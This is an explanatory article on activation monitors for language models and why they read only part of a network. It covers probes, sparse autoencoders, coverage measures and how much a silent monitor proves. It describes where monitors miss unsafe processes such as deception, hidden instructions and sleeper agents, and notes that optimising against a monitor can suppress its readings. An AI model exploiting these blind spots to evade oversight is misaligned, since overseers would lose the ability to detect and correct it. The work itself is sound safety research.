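# Monitoring only part of a neural network's internals: the coverage problem

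## How a monitor reads the inside of a network, and why it reads only part

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. As it does so, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Activation monitoring means reading some of these values, while the model runs or during testing, and turning them into a score or an alarm. Developers use it alongside older safeguards that check only a model's input and output text, because text can look harmless even when the processing behind it is harmful. A model might mislead its user, or act on an instruction hidden in a document, without writing anything a text filter would catch.

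Such a monitor reads a small part of what the network computes: often one layer or a handful of layers out of several dozen, and within them one property or a short list. Unsafe processing that leaves no trace in that part raises no alarm. (In online learning theory, "partial monitoring" is the name of a different subject, the study of decisions under incomplete feedback about losses.)

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

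Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The length of that vector is the width of the model. Each layer then adds further vectors to it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write one layer as follows, leaving out the steps that rescale the vector:

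h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. In a model with 80 layers, the final vector is a sum of 161 terms. The model converts that vector into probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

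Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains many heads that run in parallel. At every position, each head computes three vectors from the residual stream, all shorter than the stream itself: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position up to and including it, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and converts the results into weights that add to one. It then uses those weights to sum the values. The block maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream and adds it to the stream.

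The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so serving software stores them in graphics processor (GPU) memory and reuses them. Much of what the model carries forward from a conversation is therefore in these stored keys and values, at every layer and every earlier position. The residual stream at the newest token holds only the part of this information that attention has already fetched.

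### Features, and why there can be more of them than dimensions

A vector of several thousand activations is hard to interpret one number at a time, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's own processing that activations represent, such as "this text is in French" or "the request concerns explosives". Barez and colleagues also require a feature to causally influence what the model does.

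Most monitoring tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and that its strength is roughly the dot product of the activation vector with that direction. Simple linear classifiers work for many properties, and adding a direction to the activations often changes behaviour in the expected way. Both findings support the hypothesis. But researchers have also found features with nonlinear structure, and features spread over several interacting groups of directions, so the hypothesis is best taken as an approximation that works for only some features.

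A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the idea that a network can represent many more than d features by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features stored in a single number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means the first feature is present, and −1 means the second is. A value of 0 normally means neither is present, but it can also mean both are, and this is the only case in which the readout is wrong. If p is 1%, the two features coincide on average once in 10,000 inputs.

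How much of a feature a monitor recovers depends heavily on the readout rule. A rule that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature at p = 1%, while the best purely linear rule recovers half, however rare the features are. A linear readout can therefore be weak even when the network stores the feature almost perfectly.

Superposition can also lose information outright. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. When only one is active, a simple nonlinear rule recovers it exactly. When all three are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and no monitor reading the activation could tell this apart from none being active.

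In a wide model the overlaps can be much smaller. If a model of width 8,192 stores a million features along random directions, two of those directions typically overlap by about 0.011, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A bound that Shi and colleagues cite implies that no arrangement could bring the largest overlap below roughly that figure. With 50 features active at equal strength, a readout along one of them would pick up stray contributions of around 0.08 from the others, against a signal of 1. With all million active, the stray part would be about eleven times the signal, so the arrangement works only if few features are active at once.

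Whether large language models use superposition remains unproven. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that the tools that recover interpretable features can do so even without superposition. The hypothesis still influences how researchers design these tools, and it is why a complete list of features for one layer might run into the millions.

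### The linear probe and the sparse autoencoder

The simplest instrument is the linear probe, a small classifier that reads one property from one activation vector:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b, and the score lies between 0 and 1. In a toy model of width 3, suppose w = (0.8, 1.0, 0.6) and b = −1. For the activation h = (1.2, −0.5, 2.0), the dot product is 0.96 − 0.50 + 1.20 = 1.66. Adding b gives 0.66, which the sigmoid turns into a score of about 0.66 (the near match is a coincidence). An alarm threshold of 0.5 would flag this token.

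Now take h = (6.2, −4.5, 2.0), a very different activation. The dot product is 4.96 − 4.50 + 1.20, which is again 1.66. The score is the same because the change in h is perpendicular to w, and a linear probe can't detect such changes. At width 8,192, a single probe misses any change confined to the 8,191 dimensions perpendicular to its direction.

To build a probe, developers run the model on examples labelled "yes" or "no" for the property, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels. Another method, which requires less computation, sets w to the average activation on the "yes" examples minus the average on the "no" examples. To score a whole answer, the monitor also needs a rule for combining the scores of single tokens, such as taking the mean or the maximum. Developers usually train a probe at every layer and keep the one that performs best.

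A high score on test data shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the property, but not that the model uses that information. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. One standard check is to compare it with the same kind of probe trained on random labels. Barez and colleagues accept that a probe can serve as an alarm without any causal account of the model, since an alarm only has to detect. But to train the probe, someone must first think of the property and collect examples of it.

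Sparse autoencoders remove that requirement, at least at the stage of finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. The function σ sets weak values to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up the columns of W_out, each multiplied by its strength in z. Those columns are the learned feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. In the basic version, training minimises

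‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Later versions enforce sparsity more directly, for example by keeping only the k strongest features.

*HalluSAE* (2026), a project on detecting hallucinations, used a dictionary of 131,072 features for each of the 42 layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each dictionary was about 37 times the width of the model, with some 25 to 42 features active at a time. Together, the dictionaries contained 5.5 million features for a model that is small by current standards.

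The rebuilt vector never exactly equals the original. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the error of several published autoencoders at layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B. A dictionary of about 16,000 features, with 38 active on average, left 22.6% of the variance in the activations unexplained, while a dictionary of about 64,000 features, with 118 active on average, left 12.1%. A monitor that reads only dictionary features misses this remainder.

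### What reading everything would cost

A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 might store each number in two bytes. Saving its residual stream once per layer would then take 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, for every token. A thousand-token conversation would take about 1.3 GB, while its text would fit in a few kilobytes. A million such conversations would take about 1.3 petabytes.

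This leaves out most of the other places a monitor could read. If each layer has 64 attention heads, the full attention weights for a thousand tokens add about 10 GB, and their size grows with the square of the number of tokens.

However, a monitor doesn't have to save what it reads. A linear probe can run on the GPU beside the model and pass on a single number. One probe at each of the 80 layers takes about 1.3 million arithmetic operations per token. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion parameters and needs around 140 billion operations per token, so the probes add about 0.001% to the computation, which is too little to justify probing only one layer.

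Operators who want to store the activations or analyse them elsewhere have to move them off the GPU, which is harder. The usual method attaches hooks, small pieces of code that copy out a value whenever the model computes it. Ordinary hooks interrupt the GPU and disable some of the optimisations that make serving fast. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DMI-Lib that avoids most of these problems. It copies each value into a reserved buffer on the GPU, then moves the buffer's contents to the host computer in the background while the model keeps running.

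They tested it on three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using real user conversations for the offline runs. The table gives the slowdown relative to the same model without extraction.

| What the system exported | DMI-Lib | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Offline batches: one vector per layer plus two final outputs | 1.0–3.3% | 20.0–42.5% (best alternative) |
| Offline batches: seven reading points per layer | 0.4–6.8% | 34.0–59.8% (ordinary hooks) |
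| Prompt processing only: all 325 reading points, attention weights included | 575–726% | 807% (ordinary hooks) |

Exporting the per-layer vectors for every request in live serving added about 6% overhead on average. An existing plug-in for the same serving software made the wait for the first token 10 to 15 times longer, even at one request per second.

The last row of the table shows a limit that better software does not remove. Data leaves the GPU over a connection with fixed bandwidth. When the model produces activations faster than the connection can carry them, either the model waits or the system discards some data. Yu and colleagues let the operator choose. In one test, switching off some reading points kept the slowdown between 0.4% and 16.9%. In another, skipping some requests cut the slowdown from 692% to 56%. Skipping requests leaves whole conversations unobserved, and one of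 the built-in rules skips the newest requests first.

Attention weights are also hard to record because fast attention code computes them in fused steps and never exposes the full table. A hook therefore has nothing to copy unless the operator modifies that code or switches to a slower version.

These measurements cover exporting the data but not analyzing it. The largest model tested is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the main runs kept the exported data in memory (writing to disk added about 5% in a separate test). Even so, the results weaken the argument that hardware limits a monitor to reading one or two layers, because the overhead of exporting the residual stream at every layer looks acceptable, though the overhead of exporting everything does not.

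Dictionaries are a bigger burden than transport. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released autoencoders for all layers of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but only for selected layers of the 27-billion version. They named the high cost of training a full set as an obstacle for researchers outside industry. Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor in December 2025 that covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Google DeepMind's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists autoencoders at three places in every layer, a pattern that would take 240 dictionaries on an 80-layer model. The release also includes cross-layer transcoders, which use sparse features to model computation across several layers, but only for the two smallest models.

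Running the dictionaries also takes compute. With a million features per layer, the encoder for one layer of the 80-layer model has about 8 billion weights. Encoders for all 80 layers have about 655 billion, more than nine times as many as the model itself.

Someone then has to work out what each feature means. With a million features per layer and 80 layers, there are 80 million to label. At one minute each, this would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 670 years. In practice, researchers use language models, which look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write a description. This makes the labeling manageable, but the descriptions contain errors, and a dangerous feature with a harmless label is effectively left out of the monitor. Barez and colleagues consider choosing which of the millions of features to monitor an unsolved problem.

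They list false positives as another, and the two are connected. Suppose each alarm goes off on a share α of harmless conversations, and the alarms are independent. With K alarms, the share of harmless conversations that set off at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^K

With α = 0.1%, a single alarm flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. If alarms were independent, a hundred would flag 9.5% of harmless conversations, and a thousand would flag 63%. Real alarms on related features tend to go off together, so the true figure would usually be lower, though how much lower depends on the features. To keep the total at 1% with a thousand independent alarms, each could misfire only about once in 100,000 harmless conversations. Developers can reach that rate by raising the thresholds, but each alarm then misses more of the unsafe cases it was built to catch. Even at 1%, a service with a million harmless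 conversations a day would have 10,000 false alarms to review. For a monitor that reads only the residual stream, false alarms probably limit how many alarms developers can use well before the hardware does.

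## What coverage means and what a silent monitor shows

False alarms and the cost of dictionaries keep monitors small, so most of what a model computes goes unmonitored. Developers therefore need a way to state how much a monitor covers and to decide what they can conclude when it raises no alarm. "Coverage" can mean at least three things, and a monitor can have good coverage in one sense but poor coverage in another.

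### Three kinds of coverage

Location coverage is the share of a model's layers, token positions and components that a monitor reads. Feature coverage is the share of the properties represented in the model that the monitor can detect. Case coverage is the share of unsafe situations in which the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose one developer trains a probe for "the request concerns explosives" at every layer of the 80-layer model and runs all 80 probes on every token. This monitor has full location coverage of the residual stream, but its feature coverage is close to zero because it detects one property out of what may be millions. If the model misleads a user about a medical question, all 80 probes will probably stay silent. Another developer runs a dictionary of a million features only at layer 40. This monitor's feature coverage may be high, at least for properties present at that layer,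 but its location coverage is one layer in 80, or 1.25%.

Case coverage can be high when both of the other figures are low. Suppose a service has 1,000 unsafe conversations in a month: 900 requests for help with explosives, and 100 in which the model deceives its user. An explosives probe at one layer catches 95% of the requests and none of the deception. It flags 855 conversations, so its case coverage is 85.5%. If the mix reverses the next month, the same probe flags 95 conversations and its case coverage drops to 9.5%, even though the monitor hasn't changed. A monitor that reads every layer with a full dictionary can still have low case coverage if its operators set high thresholds to limit false alarms.

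Operators care most about case coverage, which is also the hardest kind to measure. Layer coverage is easy to measure by counting layers. Feature coverage depends on how many properties a model represents, which nobody knows. Case coverage requires a complete list of unsafe situations, including those nobody has thought of. Recall on a test set estimates case coverage only for situations like those in the test set.

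### States that a monitor cannot tell apart

Write h for the complete internal state of the model on one input, meaning every activation at every layer and position. The monitor receives only a reading r(h), and computes its alarm from that reading with some rule a. It follows that

if r(h₁) = r(h₂), then a(r(h₁)) = a(r(h₂))

whatever the rule a is. If a safe state and an unsafe state give the same reading, the monitor treats them alike, and more training data or a cleverer classifier on the same reading won't change that. The toy probe that gave two very different activations the same score of 0.66 was an example.

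Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a general theory of evaluation on this fact. An observer's readings sort all possible situations into cells, and the observer cannot tell apart situations in the same cell. In one worked example, a grader marks mathematical solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A grader who looks only at the final answer sorts them into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution, and no marking scheme for final answers, however long, can separate the two.

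For probes, this result means that if two inputs give different readings, the model must represent them differently, but if they give the same reading, the model may still represent them differently. A probe can prove that a distinction is absent only if it preserves all the information in the representation it reads, and then only for that representation. Nearly every practical probe discards much of that information. A linear probe reduces each activation vector to one number, and once an operator applies a threshold to that number, the only possible readings are alarm and no alarm.

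This rules out proof of absence, which is a high standard. Merging two states does harm only if the model can produce both and one is safe while the other is unsafe. A probe can merge billions of harmless states without losing anything that matters for safety. The theory does not determine how often a given probe merges safe states with unsafe ones, so that has to be measured.

The theory also doesn't account for how hard it is to compute anything from a reading. A filter that receives the full text of a prompt already separates every pair of different prompts, so by Mahran's standard a probe inside the model could add nothing. In practice the probe may add a lot, because the model has already extracted the text's meaning and may have stored it in a form that a simple classifier can use. Mahran accepts that being able to separate two inputs is necessary for judging them correctly but far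 from sufficient.

A new monitor adds something to an existing set only if it separates two situations that none of the others separates. Suppose a second grader sees only whether the reasoning is valid. This grader sorts solutions into only two cells and is cruder than the first, but together the two graders can tell all 20 solutions apart. Another grader who sees only final answers would add nothing, however careful. Mahran notes that software engineers have long used the same rule to shrink test suites, dropping a test when the remaining tests cover every requirement it covers.

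This suggests that a rough probe on a neglected property may be more useful than a better probe on a property that the monitor already covers. But a second probe for the same property will almost always satisfy the criterion too. Two such probes almost never end up with exactly the same direction, so each separates some states that the other merges, and the difference may have nothing to do with safety. Real readings are also noisy, so a second probe can help by averaging out the errors of the first, a benefit that the theory does not model.

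### From "no alarm" to "no unsafe process"

An operator who infers from a silent monitor that the model is doing nothing unsafe relies on five premises:

1. Any unsafe process in the model ran while the monitor was reading.
2. It left a trace in the layers, positions and components that the monitor reads.
3. The trace affected a property that the monitor can register.
4. The effect was large enough to cross the alarm threshold.
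5. The monitor still works as it did when its developers tested it.

A monitor may stay silent in testing because the process it is meant to detect never runs. A model might behave unsafely only after a particular phrase, or only when it has access to certain tools. If the monitor stays silent through a million test conversations without the phrase, the model could still be unsafe when the phrase appears. This problem is smaller in deployment because the monitor runs on real traffic, unless the operator skips some conversations to save bandwidth.

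Location coverage is about whether an unsafe process leaves a trace where the monitor reads, and feature coverage is about whether the trace is in a property the monitor registers. Developers can check both for the unsafe processes they have examples of. For the rest, they have to rely on an argument that unknown processes will resemble known ones.

Developers can measure whether effects cross the threshold, again on known examples, but the measurement goes out of date. Barez and colleagues warn that when the inputs change, an internal feature may stop tracking its concept, and a monitor built on it can fail without an error message. The operator then sees no alerts, just as when all traffic is harmless. Optimisation against a known monitor can also lower its readings while the unsafe behaviour remains.

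### How much silence lowers the probability

A silent monitor is still evidence, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model contains an unsafe process. The process leaves one trace, which is equally likely to be in any of the possible locations, and the monitor reads 30% of them. If the trace is in a location the monitor reads, the monitor detects the process 90% of the time. It never raises a false alarm.

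Out of 1,000 such models, 100 contain the process. In 30 of these the trace is in a location the monitor reads, and the monitor catches 27. It is silent on the other 973 models, 73 of which contain the process. Silence therefore lowers the probability that a model contains the process from 10% to 73/973, or about 7.5%. With full location coverage, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 and miss 10. It would then be silent on 910 models, and the probability would fall to 10/910, or about 1.1%.

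In general, with prior probability p, location coverage c and detection rate d,

P(unsafe | silence) = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

In this example, an alarm would prove that the model is unsafe, because there are no false alarms, while silence lowers the probability that it is unsafe by only 2.5 percentage points, to 7.5%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probability after silence would be almost the same (7.6%), but about one alarm in four would come from a safe model. Limited feature coverage makes silence even weaker evidence. If the monitor could register only half of the relevant properties, the probability after silence would be 8.8%.

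More tests with the same monitor help only by removing the chance that it misses a trace in the locations it reads. Suppose the developers run ten tests, the process runs in every one, and the monitor stays silent each time. The monitor reads the same 30% of locations in every test, so if the trace is in the other 70%, all ten tests were bound to be silent. The probability is therefore about 7.2%, and a thousand more tests would leave it there. Treating the tests as independent would wrongly give about 0.5%.

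The weakest assumption is probably that danger is equally likely at every location. Developers choose which layers and features to monitor because known unsafe examples showed up there, so the monitored 30% of locations may hold far more than 30% of the traces left by similar processes, though the share could be much smaller for other kinds of process. A process may also leave several traces, because the residual stream carries forward what each layer adds. The table keeps the prior at 10% and the detection rate at 90% and varies the assumption about where traces occur.

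| Where an unsafe process leaves its trace | Chance of an alarm if the process is present | Probability of the process after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere with equal chance; monitor reads 30% | 27% | 7.5% |
| 80% of the time in the part the monitor reads | 72% | 3.0% |
| 5% of the time in the part the monitor reads | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| In five places, independently; monitor reads 30% | 79% | 2.3% |
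| Anywhere; monitor reads everything | 90% | 1.1% |

With the same 30% location coverage, the result can be anywhere from 2.3% to 9.6%. The row with five independent traces is optimistic, because the traces would often be copies of one signal at successive layers, and a probe that targets the wrong property at one layer will do the same at the next. But the row does show that a monitor with low location coverage can still be effective. The calculation requires the share of likely danger that the monitor can reach, which can't be found by counting layers.

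### Stating how much someone examined

Barez and colleagues discuss the same gap for research on model internals in general, under the heading "The Partial Coverage Issue". In their hypothetical example, a team analyzes 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out some computation, and the deception circuit may be in the 70% that the team didn't analyze.

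In another of their examples, a safety team examines a model after additional safety training. It picks the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that causally contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-looking descriptions can also contribute to deception, and the selection left them out. This mistake differs from reading too few layers, because the team chose features by their descriptions and could still have missed these if it had run a sparse autoencoder at every layer.

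Researchers may only partly understand even the parts of a network they have examined thoroughly. A circuit that accounts for a behaviour on test examples may not account for it on unusual inputs, or a backup pathway may produce the same behaviour after researchers remove the main one. Barez and colleagues also describe successive attempts to explain networks trained on group operations, a narrow mathematical task. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. If this can happen with such a limited task, having examined a large share of a network is weak evidence that researchers understand a large share of it.

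They advise stating the fraction of behaviours, features or computations examined, along with the tools and their limits, and wording the conclusion to match. For example, a team should write that it found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each part contributes to the output), not that no such circuit exists. They also recommend adding behavioural testing, adversarial evaluation and, where possible, formal verification.

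The advice is sound, but the fraction is hard to state because it depends on what one counts. Barez and colleagues say their own 30% figure assumes that someone can quantify the measure. Consider a monitor that reads the residual stream after layer 40 of 80. By number of layers, it covers 1.25%. But the stream there contains 81 of the 161 terms that make up the final vector, so one could also claim 50%. With features, the percentage depends on the dictionary. A thousand features are about 6% of a dictionary with 16,000 entries and under 2% of one with 64,000, and researchers have trained dictionaries of both sizes on the same layer of the same model. A percentage alone can therefore mislead even when it is accurate. A more useful report would name the layers, positions and properties that the monitor reads and the kinds of input on which the developers ran it.

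### Enumerative safety

One way to solve the problem would be to examine every feature in a model. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety, and the usual reference for it is *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. If researchers had a complete list of a model's features and found none for deception, they could conclude that the model has no such feature. Today they can only report that they did not find one.

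The argument is valid if the list is complete, if the descriptions are correct, and if anything dangerous shows up in a single feature. All three conditions are doubtful. Learned dictionaries leave out part of what activations contain, and automatic descriptions contain errors. The third condition may be the most troublesome, since even a perfect list would not guarantee it. An unsafe process could combine features that are harmless on their own, such as a user's location, an interest in chemistry and a plan with several steps. A layer with a million features has about 500 billion pairs of them. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take one person about four million working years. Most pairs never matter, but nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which ones do.

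People often reply that safety doesn't require a complete list. Barez and colleagues report the view that partial understanding, combined with strong behavioural safeguards, may already meet acceptable standards for general AI services. On this view, waiting for full transparency would delay useful applications and feedback from real use. They endorse deployment under well-defined practical thresholds, except in cases such as high-stakes domains.

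The numbers from the earlier calculation support a modest version of this reply. Suppose behavioural tests alone catch half of all unsafe processes. If they find nothing, the probability of an unsafe process falls from 10% to 5.3%. Adding the silent monitor with 30% location coverage lowers it to 3.9%, provided the tests and the monitor miss cases independently. If the monitor catches only processes that the tests also catch, the figure stays at 5.3%. If it catches only processes that the tests miss, the figure falls to 2.5%. The value of a partial monitor therefore depends heavily on whether it catches what the other safeguards miss, which is again Mahran's criterion for added observers. Barez and colleagues cite encouraging work on "sleeper agents", models trained to hide a deceptive behaviour. Standard behavioural evaluations missed the behaviour, but researchers could detect it from activations.

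### The history of neuron coverage

Researchers testing image networks tried to measure coverage several years before anyone monitored large language models this way. They started from code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Software engineers use it to find untested code, and safety standards for aircraft software require a strict version of it.

Code coverage tells testers little about a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on learned numbers and almost any input runs all of the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed to count neurons instead:

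neuron coverage = neurons activated above a threshold t by at least one test input / all neurons

Test coverage measures which parts of a network the test inputs activate, whereas monitor coverage measures which parts an observer reads. In both cases, a percentage of internal parts stands in for a claim about failures nobody has found.

The original argument for the measure was plausible. Pei and colleagues describe a simple network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, random testing will rarely reveal the error, because few pictures activate both neurons. Their tool compared several networks trained for the same task and treated disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong. It changed ordinary inputs step by step to make the networks disagree and to activate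 more neurons. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including a driving network that steered correctly in one image but into a guardrail in a slightly darker version. Its inputs also reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs.

But the tool had two goals, and the result does not show which one led it to the errors. Coverage also does not measure whether neurons are active together. In the red-nose example, a picture of an ordinary nose and a picture of a red car would together cover both neurons without activating them at the same time. Pei and colleagues themselves wrote that high neuron coverage alone might not produce many errors.

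In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sun, Huang and colleagues pointed out that a few training inputs can be enough for 100% neuron coverage. They proposed stricter criteria modelled on the aircraft standard, under which a test must show that changing one feature alone changes a feature in the next layer. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the errors credited to high coverage more likely came from adversarial search, which deliberately looks for inputs that fool a network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

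The most direct test came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard attack algorithms, which alter images slightly to make a network err, so that they also increased neuron coverage. They used these to generate 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks, then checked whether suites with higher coverage exposed more errors. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images; coverage and naturalness were negatively correlated in 44 of 64 results. The researchers warned against using coverage as the goal of test generation, since increasing it can make the tests worse in other ways, but they did not call the metric useless.

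The percentage also depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same input covers 67% of a six-neuron network at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

More refined measures did not clearly do better. "Surprise coverage" rates how unusual the activations are compared with those from training, divides the range of ratings into bins, and counts how many bins the tests fill. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared such measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed. One version of surprise coverage correlated positively with faults in 3 of 30 configurations, and another never had a significant positive correlation. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts an experiment by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on tests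 chosen to raise coverage and found that network quality did not rise with coverage. A tester can't use a score with no maximum to judge how much remains untested. NLC, a prominent newer metric, has no maximum, so *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that it is not a coverage criterion.

This evidence applies only indirectly to monitors for language models, because most of it comes from image networks and much of it uses successful adversarial attacks as a stand-in for faults. It does show that the number of internal parts covered can increase without more faults being found. Anyone who reports a monitor's coverage as a share of layers or features should expect the same problem until measurements show otherwise.

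Neuron coverage has since been applied to language models, with somewhat better results when used to flag unusual inputs. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found significant differences in coverage between normal queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and proposed using these differences to detect attacks in real time. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that adversarial inputs add significantly more coverage to a test suite than benign ones do. Flagging unusual inputs may well be useful for a monitor, but it doesn't measure how many unsafe behaviours the tests have missed.

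## What can be seen from one layer

A monitor that reads layer 40 of an 80-layer model covers only 1.25% of the model's layers. However, the design of a transformer implies that the residual stream at one layer, taken over all token positions, determines everything that the later layers compute. How much a monitor gains from this depends on which positions it reads and on what its classifier can extract from them.

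### One layer as a complete cut

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out the equations of a transformer. Apart from the model's fixed weights, a layer's only input is the previous layer's residual stream. If H(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at every position, then

H(ℓ+1) = F(H(ℓ))

where F is a fixed function that differs from layer to layer. Applying the next layer's function gives H(ℓ+2), and so on up to the last layer. H(40) therefore fixes every activation in layers 41 to 80. Every path from the input text to the output passes through it, which makes it a complete cut through the computation.

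This matters for safety because anything the first 40 layers compute can affect the rest of the pass only through H(40). Suppose that by layer 30 a model represents a conversation as a test, and this changes its answer. H(40) must then differ from what it would have been without that representation. A monitor that kept all of H(40) would fail to distinguish two internal states only if the remaining layers computed the same thing from both.

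The cut is large, at 8.2 million numbers (about 16 MB at two bytes each) for a conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model of width 8,192. An architecture that passes early activations directly to later layers would create paths around it. The cut also covers only one pass over a fixed text. When the model adds a token, the first 40 layers process it using keys and values that they stored for earlier tokens. H(40) at the old positions doesn't determine those keys and values, so the monitor has to read layer 40 at the new position as well.

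### Reading only the last token

A common shortcut is to read only the last token of the prompt, so that the monitor can score a request before the model answers. At layer 40 of the example model, this means reading 8,192 of the 8.2 million numbers. These 8,192 numbers no longer form a cut, because attention in the later layers can fetch information from the other positions.

Take a toy model whose residual stream has one number per position. Position 1 holds s, which is 1 if a document contains a hidden instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The last position holds 0.3 in both cases. In the next layer, an attention head at the last position gives weight 0.9 to position 1 and 0.1 to itself, and adds the weighted sum to the stream. The last position becomes

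0.3 + 0.9s + 0.1 × 0.3

which is 1.23 with the instruction and 0.33 without it. One layer earlier, no monitor of the last position could have told the two documents apart, although the layer as a whole held the answer. In a real model attention weights are never exactly zero, so some trace of the instruction would usually reach the last position earlier, but it might be too faint for a probe to use.

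Moving the monitor to the final layer solves the problem for one token. The last position's final vector determines the probabilities for the next token, so anything that affects them has already reached that vector. Information that the model will use later may still be elsewhere, so a probe on the last prompt token can miss something the model retrieves only when it generates the 200th token of its answer.

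Developers can avoid this by running the probe at every position, which gives the monitor access to the whole cut at its layer. But most such monitors score each token separately and combine the scores, so they have trouble detecting evidence that is suspicious only when several positions are considered together.

### Results that never reach the monitored layer

Information in a transformer moves only forward through the text and upward through the layers. A result computed at layer 60 can therefore reach later positions in two ways. Attention can carry it to layers above 60 at those positions, or it can influence the choice of the next token, which then enters the model at the first layer.

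Information from later layers reaches a monitor at layer 40 only through the tokens the model generates. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes up 131,072 bits. Suppose that at token 500, the choice to give a misleading answer first appears at layer 60. Layers 61 to 80 can store that choice in their keys and values and use it for the rest of the conversation. Layer 40 never receives those keys and values, however many tokens the monitor reads.

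The cut still holds, because H(40) contains everything needed to compute the choice, even though later layers compute it. The choice doesn't stay hidden for long if the model acts on it, since each further token gives the lower layers more information about what the model is doing. After a few misleading sentences, layer 40 may well represent that the text is misleading. The monitor would then raise its alarm only after the user has read part of the answer.

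A higher layer comes after more of the computation, but the layers below it may have already discarded intermediate results. Those results can no longer affect the current prediction from that layer onward, though they might have shown an observer how the model arrived at it.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Being a complete cut is also less of a distinction than it sounds, because the prompt is one too. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, processing data can't increase the information it carries about anything else. Layer 40 therefore holds no more information than the text about whether, say, a request is dangerous. (The argument takes the network as given. Someone who wants to know whether a network contains a backdoor can learn things from its activations that no prompt reveals.)

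A probe can still help, because the model has already partly processed the text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to measure that advantage. For example, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information about the sender's plans, since anyone with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. But a real reader has limited computing power and can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message makes its information usable, even though it adds no information in the classical sense.

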